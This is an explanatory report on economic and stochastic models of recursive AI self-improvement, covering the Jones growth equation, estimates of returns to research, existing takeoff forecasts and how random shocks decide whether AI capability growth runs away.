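# Random shocks and runaway growth in AI progress

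## How AI research can feed on itself, and when a model without chance runs away

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems in the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers at AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and look for faster training methods. If the improved systems then take on more of the research, or do it better, progress may speed up. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, which he called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better one and human intelligence would fall far behind.

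Each improvement in such a loop adds research capacity, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Economists have studied these opposing effects for decades in models of endogenous growth, where growth results from research and investment within the model instead of a trend that the modeller assumes. Over the past decade, economists and AI researchers have applied the same equations to AI.

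Nearly all of these models are deterministic, so the parameters and starting point determine the whole path of growth, including whether it runs away. Real research also depends on chance. A breakthrough may come early or late, a shipment of chips may fail, or a government may order a pause. The effect of chance is hard to follow without first understanding the deterministic case, which takes a few lines of algebra.

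### The Jones equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write A for the capability level, the quantity that grows. In most applications to AI it stands for the efficiency of software, so that a doubling of A means the same work on half the computing power. Write I for research input, the amount of research labour at work, and g for the growth rate of A. Then

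g = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The constant θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time on coordination, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the field advances. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a research team of fixed size can achieve.

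With a fixed team, any β above zero makes growth fade, so steady growth needs a workforce that keeps expanding. If research input rises by n per cent a year, the growth rate of A settles at g = (λ/β)n, where the gain from extra researchers (λn) just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas (βg). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the percentage gain in A from a sustained one per cent rise in research input. One can estimate r by dividing the past growth of A by the past growth of research effort.

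### When AI does the research

Suppose now that AI systems do all of the research. Research input is then the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, and that number is computing power times efficiency. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same step in much older work by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec. With computing power fixed, I rises in proportion to A, and the Jones equation becomes

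g = k A^ψ, with ψ = λ − β

where k gathers up the constants. The exponent ψ (psi) is the feedback exponent: it gives how strongly the growth rate of A rises with A itself. A doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies it by 2^(−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last. That is the same as r above 1. (Ord writes the equation for the absolute change in A and uses the letter r for the exponent there, 1 + λ − β. His r is therefore 1 + ψ, though the dividing line falls at 1 on both definitions.)

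The growth rate has a simple law of motion. A rises at the proportional rate g, and g varies as the power ψ of A, so g itself rises at the proportional rate ψg:

dg/dt = ψg²

For an initial growth rate g₀, the solution is g = g₀/(1 − ψg₀t). If ψ is positive, the denominator falls to zero at time 1/(ψg₀), and both the growth rate and A go to infinity at that date. This is called runaway growth, or explosion. If ψ is negative, the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. If ψ is zero, growth is exponential.

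The table compares β = 0.8 with β = 1.25. Both cases have λ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 1 a year. If that rate held, A would multiply by 2.7 in a year, close to the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses for current AI.

| Years | Growth rate, β = 0.8 (r = 1.25, ψ = 0.2) | A, β = 0.8 | Growth rate, β = 1.25 (r = 0.8, ψ = −0.25) | A, β = 1.25 |
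|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 13 | 0.67 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 98 | 0.57 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 3,125 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 5 | infinite | infinite | 0.44 | 26 |

*Own calculation from the formulas above; growth rates are per year, and A starts at 1.*

After a year the two values of A differ by only a quarter, but one path explodes four years later and the other never does. The date of the explosion is also very sensitive to ψ when ψ is small. The explosion comes after ten years at ψ = 0.1 and after twenty at ψ = 0.05.

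Computing power enters the model through g₀. When λ = 1, a one-time doubling of a developer's chips doubles the growth rate and, if growth was already going to explode, halves the time until it does. The doubling does not change ψ, so it cannot turn a fading loop into a runaway one.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Something outside the equation must limit growth before the date at which A would become infinite. The modellers claim that the curve may fit well over a large range of A before that limit takes effect.

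### Estimates of r for software

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The threshold, r = 1, is where the number of papers needed doubles each time.

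Empirical estimates of r come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort. In computer vision, where Epoch used the number of researchers as a proxy for effort, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in formal logic. Preliminary internal work at Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for vision.

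Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. The evidence favours that conclusion, but not firmly. Headcount is a crude measure of research effort, since the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew. The vision figure also concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the loop in the toy model depends on the cost of operating one. The range for r is also wide enough to change the outcome. With λ = 1 and growth starting at 1 a year, an r of 2.4 gives an explosion after 1.7 years and an r of 1.4 after 3.5 years, while an r of 0.8 gives none (own calculation). Some modellers respond by running their equations many times with different values of r.

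A feedback loop can produce rapid progress even when each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought gives an example with r = 0.7 that starts with AI systems already able to do all AI research. The first doubling of software takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, these doublings amount to a gain of about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### What the simple case leaves out

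The derivation assumed that research input rises one for one with A, but research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on experimental compute and training data among the frictions that may slow software progress. If the AI workforce multiplies but the supply of chips for experiments does not, a one per cent rise in A raises effective research input by only s per cent, where s is less than 1. The feedback exponent is then λs − β, and growth runs away only if r times s is above 1. In the example that exploded after five years, r was 1.25, so growth fades if s is below 0.8 (own calculation). If researchers and experiments substitute poorly for each other, s also falls as AI labour becomes plentiful, so a loop that starts above the threshold can later fall below it.

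Forethought answers that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips may support more and more of them. Whether that is enough depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the pair's findings as inconclusive.

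Tasks that AI cannot yet do lower s in a different way, because more copies of a system do not help with a task that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform from the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Models with a single A merge the two and so imply that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls that implausible.

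Cunningham and colleagues show how a loop with such a gap can produce a spurt and then stall. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts, each using some of the total compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If both parts use the same amount of compute at the start, even an infinite improvement in one only halves the total. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

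Ord examines delay more closely than any other limit. The equations above assume that every gain feeds back at once, but a new model takes months to design and train. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it has a minimum above zero, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so an explosion in the strict sense is impossible, however large the gains become. Ord proves that an explosion requires the generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite span, and also requires the gains to add up without bound.

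A scenario from Solomonoff satisfies both. AI researchers double computing speed in two years, the faster machines double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling takes at least three months, speed instead increases 32-fold by year four and then grows steadily at 16-fold a year (own calculation). Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. He finds it quite plausible that growth will climb from human speed to machine speed, stay exponential at the higher rate for a while, and then level off.

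It levels off because A has a ceiling. Ord lists several, and they may lie far apart. The best possible neural network could be well short of the best possible use of the same chips, and the best silicon chip could be well short of what physics allows. The training data may also have gaps that no research on the existing data can fill. An explosion that ended at one of the lower ceilings would leave AI much less advanced than one that ended at the limits of physics.

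### The condition in recent models

AI can speed up other fields besides software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which creates a second kind of feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

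A small example shows why the sum matters. Suppose a software sector and a chip sector each have a feedback exponent of −0.1 when the other stands still, and progress in the other adds 0.2 to that exponent. Growth in either sector alone fades, but if they advance in step, the exponent is 0.1 and both explode after ten years, starting from a growth rate of 1 a year (own calculation).

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce an explosion within six years. The result still holds with bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so it depends heavily on that pace. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematics by two of the same economists, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for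 software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, and the two loops with better odds depend on factories, which take longer to build than software.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, while humans still do much of the work. They treat the loop as a chain of elasticities and its strength as their product. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity from a one per cent change in another. For AI research the chain has three links: the returns to research (r), the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of capability to better algorithms. The product of the last two is s from above. Progress accelerates without outside help if the product of all three exceeds 1.

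The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to measure capability. Algorithmic efficiency and research input both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the first link about 1. The third link is about 6.5 on this scale. The loop therefore sustains itself only if one extra point on the index raises research effort by 15 per cent or more. Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain. Claude models rose by 16 points in between. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three links a little under 0.6.

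The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the result could be too high or too low. It describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent a point (own calculation), and faster work by staff raises total research effort by less than it raises their own output. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gains were growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold (own calculation). The paper concludes that current loops are too weak to sustain acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. This is compatible with the six-year explosion in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, because that simulation starts with AI already doing all software research.

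Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition through the theory of stability. He defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next. In his notation, the Jones equation with AI doing all the research gives a reproduction number of λ/β, or r. His model adds an explicit delay. However fast research goes, a small lead can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. At 1.25, for example, the lead grows by at most 25% per generation of models. He also finds that a group of laboratories that learn from one another can be above the threshold even if each would be below it alone.

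The model splits cleanly between explosion and fade because it treats the growth rate as a power of A, and Ord shows that the result depends heavily on that choice. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead, progress accelerates for ever without reaching infinity. A growth rate that keeps rising by equal steps, such as from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent a month, does not produce an explosion. Under the rule dg/dt = ψg², the steps themselves must get larger. Whether growth runs away depends on the feedback over the whole range of A, so measurements over a limited range are evidence but not proof. Ord discusses chance only briefly, writing that small random deviations will not usually change which kind of growth results unless they bring the rate of change down to zero or below at some point. This exception is important for a system whose feedback barely outweighs the forces against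 it.

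## Chance events, unknown parameters and measurement error

A forecast of AI progress can be wrong for largely unrelated reasons. One is process noise, which consists of chance events that have a lasting effect on actual progress. Suppose a government order stops a laboratory's research for three months. If A was growing at a rate of 1 a year, it ends up 22 per cent below the level it would have reached, and no later term in the equations makes up the loss. A lucky breakthrough raises A in the same lasting way.

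Parameter uncertainty is a forecaster's ignorance of a quantity that does not itself change. One example is r, the returns to research. In the model r has one value, but the data are too poor to show what it is, so Epoch's range for computer vision ran from 0.8 to 2.4.

Measurement error is the gap between a system's true capability and its score on a test. The research organisation METR reports a "time horizon" for each AI model, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model can complete at a given success rate. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that, because of a flaw in how METR fits its curve, a model that gets strictly better at some tasks can receive a lower time horizon. The next round of research still starts from the better model, despite its lower score.

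A real loss and a false reading of the same size have very different effects. In the loop with r = 1.25, which explodes after five years, a real loss of 22 per cent of A at the start delays the explosion by about three months, while a test that understates A by 22 per cent does not delay it (own calculation). The one exception is when a laboratory drops a good method because a faulty test scored it badly. The measurement error then changes the research itself and becomes process noise.

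Process noise and parameter uncertainty are easier to confuse, because both produce a range of possible outcomes. If a forecaster's best guess of r is 0.9, that guess alone implies no runaway growth. But if the forecaster's uncertainty about r follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 37 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. This chance does not recur each year, because r is already either above the threshold or not, and waiting does not change it.

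Suppose instead that r actually varied, with a new draw from the same distribution each year. Good and bad years would tend to cancel, so the chance that r averages more than 1 would be 15 per cent over ten years and 3 per cent over thirty (own calculation). With a fixed but unknown r, the chance stays at 37 per cent over any period, because a wrong estimate is wrong in the same direction every year.

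### A random walk for capability

The simplest model with process noise is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. For a capability level that rises, instead of a cost that falls, the equation is

ln A(t + 1) = ln A(t) + d + ε(t + 1)

Each year the logarithm of A rises by a drift d plus a shock ε. The shocks average zero, their standard deviation is the volatility σ, and luck in one year has no bearing on luck in the next. The model contains no feedback yet, since d stays the same however large A becomes. Over τ (tau) years, the equation adds up to

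ln A(t + τ) = ln A(t) + dτ + (sum of τ shocks)

In a random walk, every shock stays in the sum permanently. The more traditional approach fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats each departure from it as temporary, so a bad year has no lasting effect. In effect, this treats all the noise as measurement error. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

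A forecaster does not know d and has to estimate it, most simply by averaging the yearly changes over the last m years. The forecast then has two sources of error. One is the sum of the future shocks. There are τ of them, each with variance σ², so together they contribute σ²τ. The other is the error in the estimated drift. It is an average of m past shocks, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, and that multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

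forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Most of the error comes from future shocks over shorter horizons and from the estimated trend over longer ones. The table gives the figures for σ = 0.3 and five years of data.

| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from estimated trend | Standard deviation of ln A | 95% range: median forecast divided or multiplied by |
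|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 25 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 7.20 | 3.00 | 358 |

*Own calculation from the formula above, with σ known.*

If the estimated growth rate is 1 a year, the central forecast for year five is a 148-fold gain, with a 95 per cent range of about 23-fold to about 950-fold. If future shocks were the only source of uncertainty, the range would extend only a factor of 3.7 above and below the central forecast.

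Even the wider range is too narrow if σ is also estimated from the same five years of data. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured against the estimated variance, then grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5. The errors also follow a Student distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. In the five-year case, the factor of 6.4 becomes about 14 (own calculation). More frequent testing would help a forecaster estimate σ but not d, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last values of A. In this model, only a longer record gives a better estimate of the trend.

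The formula has passed a fairly demanding test. Farmer and Lafond forecast costs from past dates, using the five preceding years of changes, and compared the errors with the formula's prediction. Errors from different technologies and horizons fell onto roughly the same curve once the formula allowed for the fact that a good year tends to follow a good year. Such runs make long forecasts less accurate. If half of each shock carries over into the following year, the standard deviation in the five-year case rises from 0.95 to 1.18 (own calculation from their extended formula).

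A later test gives little support for the idea that a different forecasting rule would do better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Some of that agreement must come from the history the forecasts share, but the errors evidently depended less on the choice of rule than on what happened to the technology after the forecasts were made.

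### The average path and the typical path

Shocks to a growing quantity multiply it, so the average outcome rises above the typical one. Suppose that A either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances. The average outcome is 1.25 times the starting value after one year and 9.3 times after ten. But the typical path has as many halvings as doublings, so after ten years it is back where it began. Only 17 per cent of paths finish above the average (own calculation), because a few very lucky paths pull it up.

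The same happens in the random walk. A shock of +0.3 to ln A raises A by 35 per cent, while a shock of −0.3 lowers it by only 26 per cent. Good and bad luck cancel in the logarithm but not in A itself. For normal shocks, the average of A grows at the rate μ = d + σ²/2, while the median grows at the rate d. With A starting at 1, therefore,

mean of A = e^(μt), median of A = e^((μ − σ²/2)t)

With σ = 0.3, the mean's growth rate is 0.045 a year higher than the median's, so after ten years the mean is 57 per cent above the median. With σ = 1, the difference is 0.5 a year, and after ten years the mean is 148 times the median.

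Uncertainty about the trend widens the gap between the mean and the median further, because the variance it adds grows with the square of the horizon. In the last row of the table above, the mean is 90 times the median (own calculation). Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs partly for this reason. Under their model, the expected cost of an improving technology eventually rises without limit, even as its median cost keeps falling. This happens because the expected cost comes to depend on the small chance that the trend was never downward.

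Runaway growth is the extreme case. If the forecaster who estimates r at 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, also assumes that λ = 1 and that growth starts at 1 a year, the chance of an explosion is 12 per cent within five years and 24 per cent within ten. Because A is infinite in some of the possible cases, its average at year five is infinite. Its median at year five is a 53-fold gain, on a path where growth is already slowing (own calculation). The average of A is therefore useless here, and a forecaster has to report the median and the chance of an explosion.

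### How existing takeoff models handle chance

"Takeoff" is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff modellers mostly handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a value for each uncertain parameter, run the equations, and repeat this many times with new draws. The results vary only because the parameters differ between runs, and no chance events occur within a run.

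The AI Futures Project's model first projects when AI will take over all the coding at an AI company, then when AI will match the best human researchers, and then how quickly AI will improve itself. In the December 2025 version, with forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, the median date for full automation of coding is late 2030 and the 90th percentile is 2062. Lifland then adjusts the result for gaps in the model, such as limits on data. His final 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085.

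The takeoff results bear more directly on runaway growth. One driver of takeoff is "research taste" (skill in choosing research directions and learning from experiments). In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last, so the loop would fade. Yet successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. This is much like the example with r = 0.9, where the best guess implies no runaway but the chance of one is still more than one in three. Rising compute also speeds up takeoff in the model. The simulated chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year is 26 per cent, which Lifland raises to 30 per cent.

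Parameter draws also link early progress to late progress. In about 17 per cent of all simulations, doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier, more aggressive model. The figure is 35 per cent among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and that it also made related parameters correlated. Independent yearly shocks would create no such link, because a favourable shock in 2027 would not make one in 2028 more likely. Kokotajlo raises the possibility of modelling new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of progress, which would add process noise within each run.

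METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the same model and samples parameters in the same way. The two parameters that delay automation most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly added effective compute leads to more automated tasks. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, software efficiency in the simplified model rises by a factor of between 1,000 and 100 million by 2035.

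Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also use a Monte Carlo simulation over uncertain parameters. One parameter is how far software efficiency can rise before it reaches a limit, which they estimated by asking various people how much improvement might be possible beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a later discussion, one of the two agreed it was a fair criticism that the true uncertainty about this limit is far wider than the simulation's range. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

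Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, with an imagined planner dividing output between consumption, chips, research and other capital. Software efficiency follows an equation of the same form as the Jones equation, with no random term. The user picks the parameters or loads a ready-made set with every parameter at its median, 5th or 95th percentile. When every parameter is at its 95th percentile, the outcome can be far more extreme than the 95th percentile. With four independent parameters that matter equally, it would exceed about 1,999 of 2,000 random draws (own calculation, for normal distributions whose effects add up).

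*GATE* has an optional "uncertainty" component, but it contains no shocks either. The planner does not know how much automation a given amount of compute will bring, and assigns a probability to each of several candidate curves. The curves coincide at first, but the false ones later level off while the true one continues to full automation. Suppose that the true curve starts with a probability of 50 per cent and two false ones with 25 per cent each. When automation passes the level at which one false curve flattens, the planner discards that curve, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 67 and 33 per cent. Uncertainty makes the planner invest more cautiously, which slows progress. The modeller fixes the true curve from the start, so a "surprise" breakthrough is unexpected only to the planner.

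Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) puts growth in world output during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 per cent. It recommends reading the results as a qualitative picture, and Epoch AI's documentation adds that they depend on the chosen assumptions and are not the group's own forecasts. The range also leaves out part of the feedback, because *GATE* does not let AI speed up research outside chips and software. One reason the paper gives is that including this effect would often make growth runaway, and a planner who maximises consumption cannot easily handle infinite consumption.

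According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model still produces explosive growth near full automation when it includes investor caution and two other factors that slow growth. The growth rate is already 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

### What a model without shocks can get wrong

A single run with best-guess parameters gives a definite answer even when the case is close. At r = 0.9, it shows growth fading, although the probability of runaway growth is 37 per cent. Monte Carlo simulation corrects this, but it still treats the outcome for each value of r as certain, even near the threshold, where chance events might decide it.

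A simulation that varies only the trend will also give too narrow a range of dates. For example, if the central forecast puts a milestone five years away, with A growing at 1 a year, σ = 0.3 and five years of data, such a simulation gives the arrival date a standard deviation of about eight months. Adding future shocks raises it to about eleven months. If A grows at only 0.3 a year, with the milestone still five years away, the figures are about 2.2 and 3.2 years, because a shock of a given size then moves the arrival date by more. These standard deviations are this report's own calculations, to a first approximation.

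A deterministic path fitted to an average can also mislead. In the example of doubling and halving, a smooth curve that grows by 25 per cent a year matches the average exactly, but most actual paths end up far below it.

Defenders of the existing models can reasonably reply that parameter uncertainty may be much larger than process noise. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentile dates are more than half a century apart, while the shocks in the example above move a milestone by months. METR's range for software efficiency in 2035 covers a factor of 100,000. Nine years of shocks with σ = 0.3 would give a 95 per cent range covering a factor of about 34, and σ would have to be near 1 to match METR's range (own calculation). Uncertainty about the equations themselves may be larger still. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in 2025, its median for full coding automation moved by three to five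 years, and the group attributes more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence.

On present knowledge, the reply is probably right about forecasts that look a decade or more ahead, but it is weaker over one or two years. With five years of data, future shocks account for 83 per cent of the variance of a one-year forecast (own calculation). Process noise also adds to parameter uncertainty: the trend term in the forecast variance contains σ² because past shocks make the trend hard to estimate. Past shocks are one reason r is uncertain, though much of that uncertainty has other sources, such as crude measures of research effort.

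With twenty years of data instead of five, the contribution of uncertainty about the trend to the variance of a five-year forecast falls from 0.45 to 0.11, while the contribution of future shocks stays at 0.45. These comparisons all assume a random walk, in which a shock changes A but not the drift. In a feedback loop, the growth rate depends on A, so a shock also changes subsequent growth.

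## How the form of the noise decides whether growth can run away

In a feedback loop, a setback also slows the research that could make up for it, and a lucky year speeds up later research. Whether the loop can still run away depends on how the size of the shocks changes as A grows and, less obviously, on the convention used to calculate with them.

The standard tool is a stochastic differential equation, which describes motion with a steady part and a random part added at every instant. For a loop in which AI does the research, it is

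dA = θA^(1+ψ) dt + σA^m dW

The first term is the drift, the steady gain in A over a short time dt. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate g = θA^ψ, as in the deterministic model, with θ in place of k. The feedback exponent ψ is above zero throughout, so growth runs away when there is no noise.

The second term is the noise. W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Its change dW over a time dt is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, and does not depend on the past. The volatility σ sets the size of the shocks when A = 1, and the noise exponent m sets how that size changes with A. For example, a typical shock is the same percentage of A at every level when m = 1, while at m = 2 that percentage doubles whenever A doubles.

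### The rule for the noise exponent

Under the Itô convention, the usual one in finance and much of mathematics, the logarithm of A follows

d ln A = (θA^ψ − ½σ²A^(2m−2)) dt + σA^(m−1) dW

The subtracted term is the gap between mean and median growth from the simple random walk. It is half the variance, as before, but the variance now depends on A. The growth rate rises as A^ψ and the subtracted term as A^(2m−2), so at high A the term with the larger exponent dominates. If m is below 1 + ψ/2, the growth rate dominates and A can run away. If m is above 1 + ψ/2, the subtracted term dominates, and a path that has climbed very high tends to fall back. If m equals 1 + ψ/2, the two terms rise in proportion, and runaway growth is possible only if θ exceeds σ²/2.

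This comparison is only suggestive, because a path could in principle reach infinity by luck, against the typical direction of motion. William Feller's test determines whether this can happen, and Lee (2024) works through it in detail in *Finite Time Explosion of Stochastic Differential Equations*. The test has three steps.

1. Find the scale function p. This function relabels the levels of A so that, on the new labels, the path has no tendency to go up or down. The chance of reaching a high level b before a low level a is then (p(A₀) − p(a)) / (p(b) − p(a)), where A₀ is the starting level. The slope of p at level x is exp(−∫ 2 × drift/variance dx), which here is exp(−(2θ/σ²) ∫ x^(1+ψ−2m) dx).
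2. Let b go to infinity. If p stays finite, some paths climb for ever and never return. If p becomes infinite, every path eventually turns back, however high it has climbed.
3. Check that the climb takes a finite time, since exponential growth also climbs for ever but never reaches infinity. Feller's test uses a second integral for this. When growth outruns the noise, that integral is finite whenever the deterministic travel time, ∫ dA/(θA^(1+ψ)), is finite, which it is for any ψ above zero.

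When m is below 1 + ψ/2, the slope of p falls towards zero so fast that p stays finite, and runaway growth is possible. When m equals 1 + ψ/2, the slope is x^(−2θ/σ²), so p stays finite and runaway growth is possible only if 2θ/σ² is above 1. When m is above 1 + ψ/2, the slope settles at a positive constant, so p grows without limit and A never reaches infinity. Two of Lee's worked examples have ψ = 1, which puts the dividing line at m = 1.5. Runaway growth is possible in the example with noise of constant size (m = 0) but not in the one with noise proportional to the fifth power of A (m = 5).

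Feller's test applies to a single quantity whose future depends only on its present level. *Feller's test for explosions of stochastic Volterra equations* (2024) extends it to processes with memory, in which past shocks still affect later growth.

### What kind of research noise gives which exponent

The value of m depends on where the shocks come from. If they are unrelated to the speed of research, as when a laboratory loses a fixed share of its code and data, the percentage loss is the same at every level of A, so m = 1.

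Suppose instead that progress consists of many small, independent discoveries, each raising A by a fraction δ. A growth rate of g then requires g/δ discoveries a year, and the yearly variance of growth is (g/δ) × δ² = gδ. Because the variance is proportional to the growth rate, m = 1 + ψ/2, which is on the dividing line. Here σ² equals δθ, so the condition for runaway growth, θ above σ²/2, holds whenever δ is below 2 (own calculation). Small discoveries easily meet this condition. Discoveries with δ near 2 would be breakthroughs, which Brownian motion describes badly.

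Third, chance may affect the productivity of all research at once, so that θ itself fluctuates. For example, a government-ordered pause sets ln A back twice as far when growth is twice as fast. The noise is then proportional to the drift, and m = 1 + ψ. This is above the dividing line for every positive ψ, so under the Itô convention no loop with this kind of noise can reach infinity.

### Proportional noise and the chance of failure

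With m = 1 and ψ = 1, the slope of the scale function is e^(−2θx/σ²), and the first two steps of the test give the chance of runaway growth directly:

chance of runaway growth = 1 − exp(−2g₀/σ²)

where g₀ = θA₀ is the starting growth rate. If A starts out growing at 5 per cent a year with a volatility of 0.2, the chance is 92 per cent. Without noise, that loop would explode after 20 years. If growth starts at 1.1 a year, close to the current threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, and σ = 0.3, the chance of failure is about one in 40 billion. Even a volatility of 1 would leave an 89 per cent chance of runaway growth (own calculations).

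An exact solution shows how the other 8 per cent of paths fail in the slower case. Let M be the path that a quantity starting at 1 would follow under the same shocks but with no drift. Then

A(t) = A₀M(t) / (1 − g₀ × the sum of M from time 0 to t)

and the explosion comes when the running sum of M reaches 1/g₀. Without noise M stays at 1, and the sum reaches 20 after 20 years. With noise, the median of M falls at the rate σ²/2, and the sum over all future time is finite. On an unlucky path the total never gets to 20, so the loop misses its explosion permanently.

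Growth from outside the loop changes this result. Suppose that human researchers with expanding budgets would raise A at a steady rate n even without feedback. This adds n to the growth rate of M. If n is at least σ²/2, M no longer sinks and its sum grows without bound, so runaway growth becomes certain. The required rate is 2 per cent a year for σ = 0.2 and 4.5 per cent for σ = 0.3 (own calculation). *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) proves a similar but more general result. With proportional noise and σ = 1, explosion is certain if the growth rate never falls as the quantity grows, always exceeds one half, and rises fast enough to make a particular integral finite. Even when runaway growth is certain, it can take a long time. When outside growth is exactly σ²/2, the average wait is infinite, because some paths spend extremely long periods at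 low levels.

Weaker feedback can make runaway growth either more or less likely. With σ = 0.2 and growth starting at 5 per cent, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.2 raises the chance of runaway growth from 92 to 99.5 per cent, because a fall in A slows research less. If growth starts at only 1 per cent, below the 2 per cent that noise subtracts from median growth, the same change lowers the chance from 39 to 11 per cent, because an early lucky rise in A speeds research up less (own calculation).

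In all these failures, A sinks towards zero and never recovers. In the long run its median falls at the rate σ²/2, so at σ = 0.2 it halves about every 35 years. If A is software efficiency, this means that laboratories keep losing knowledge for decades.

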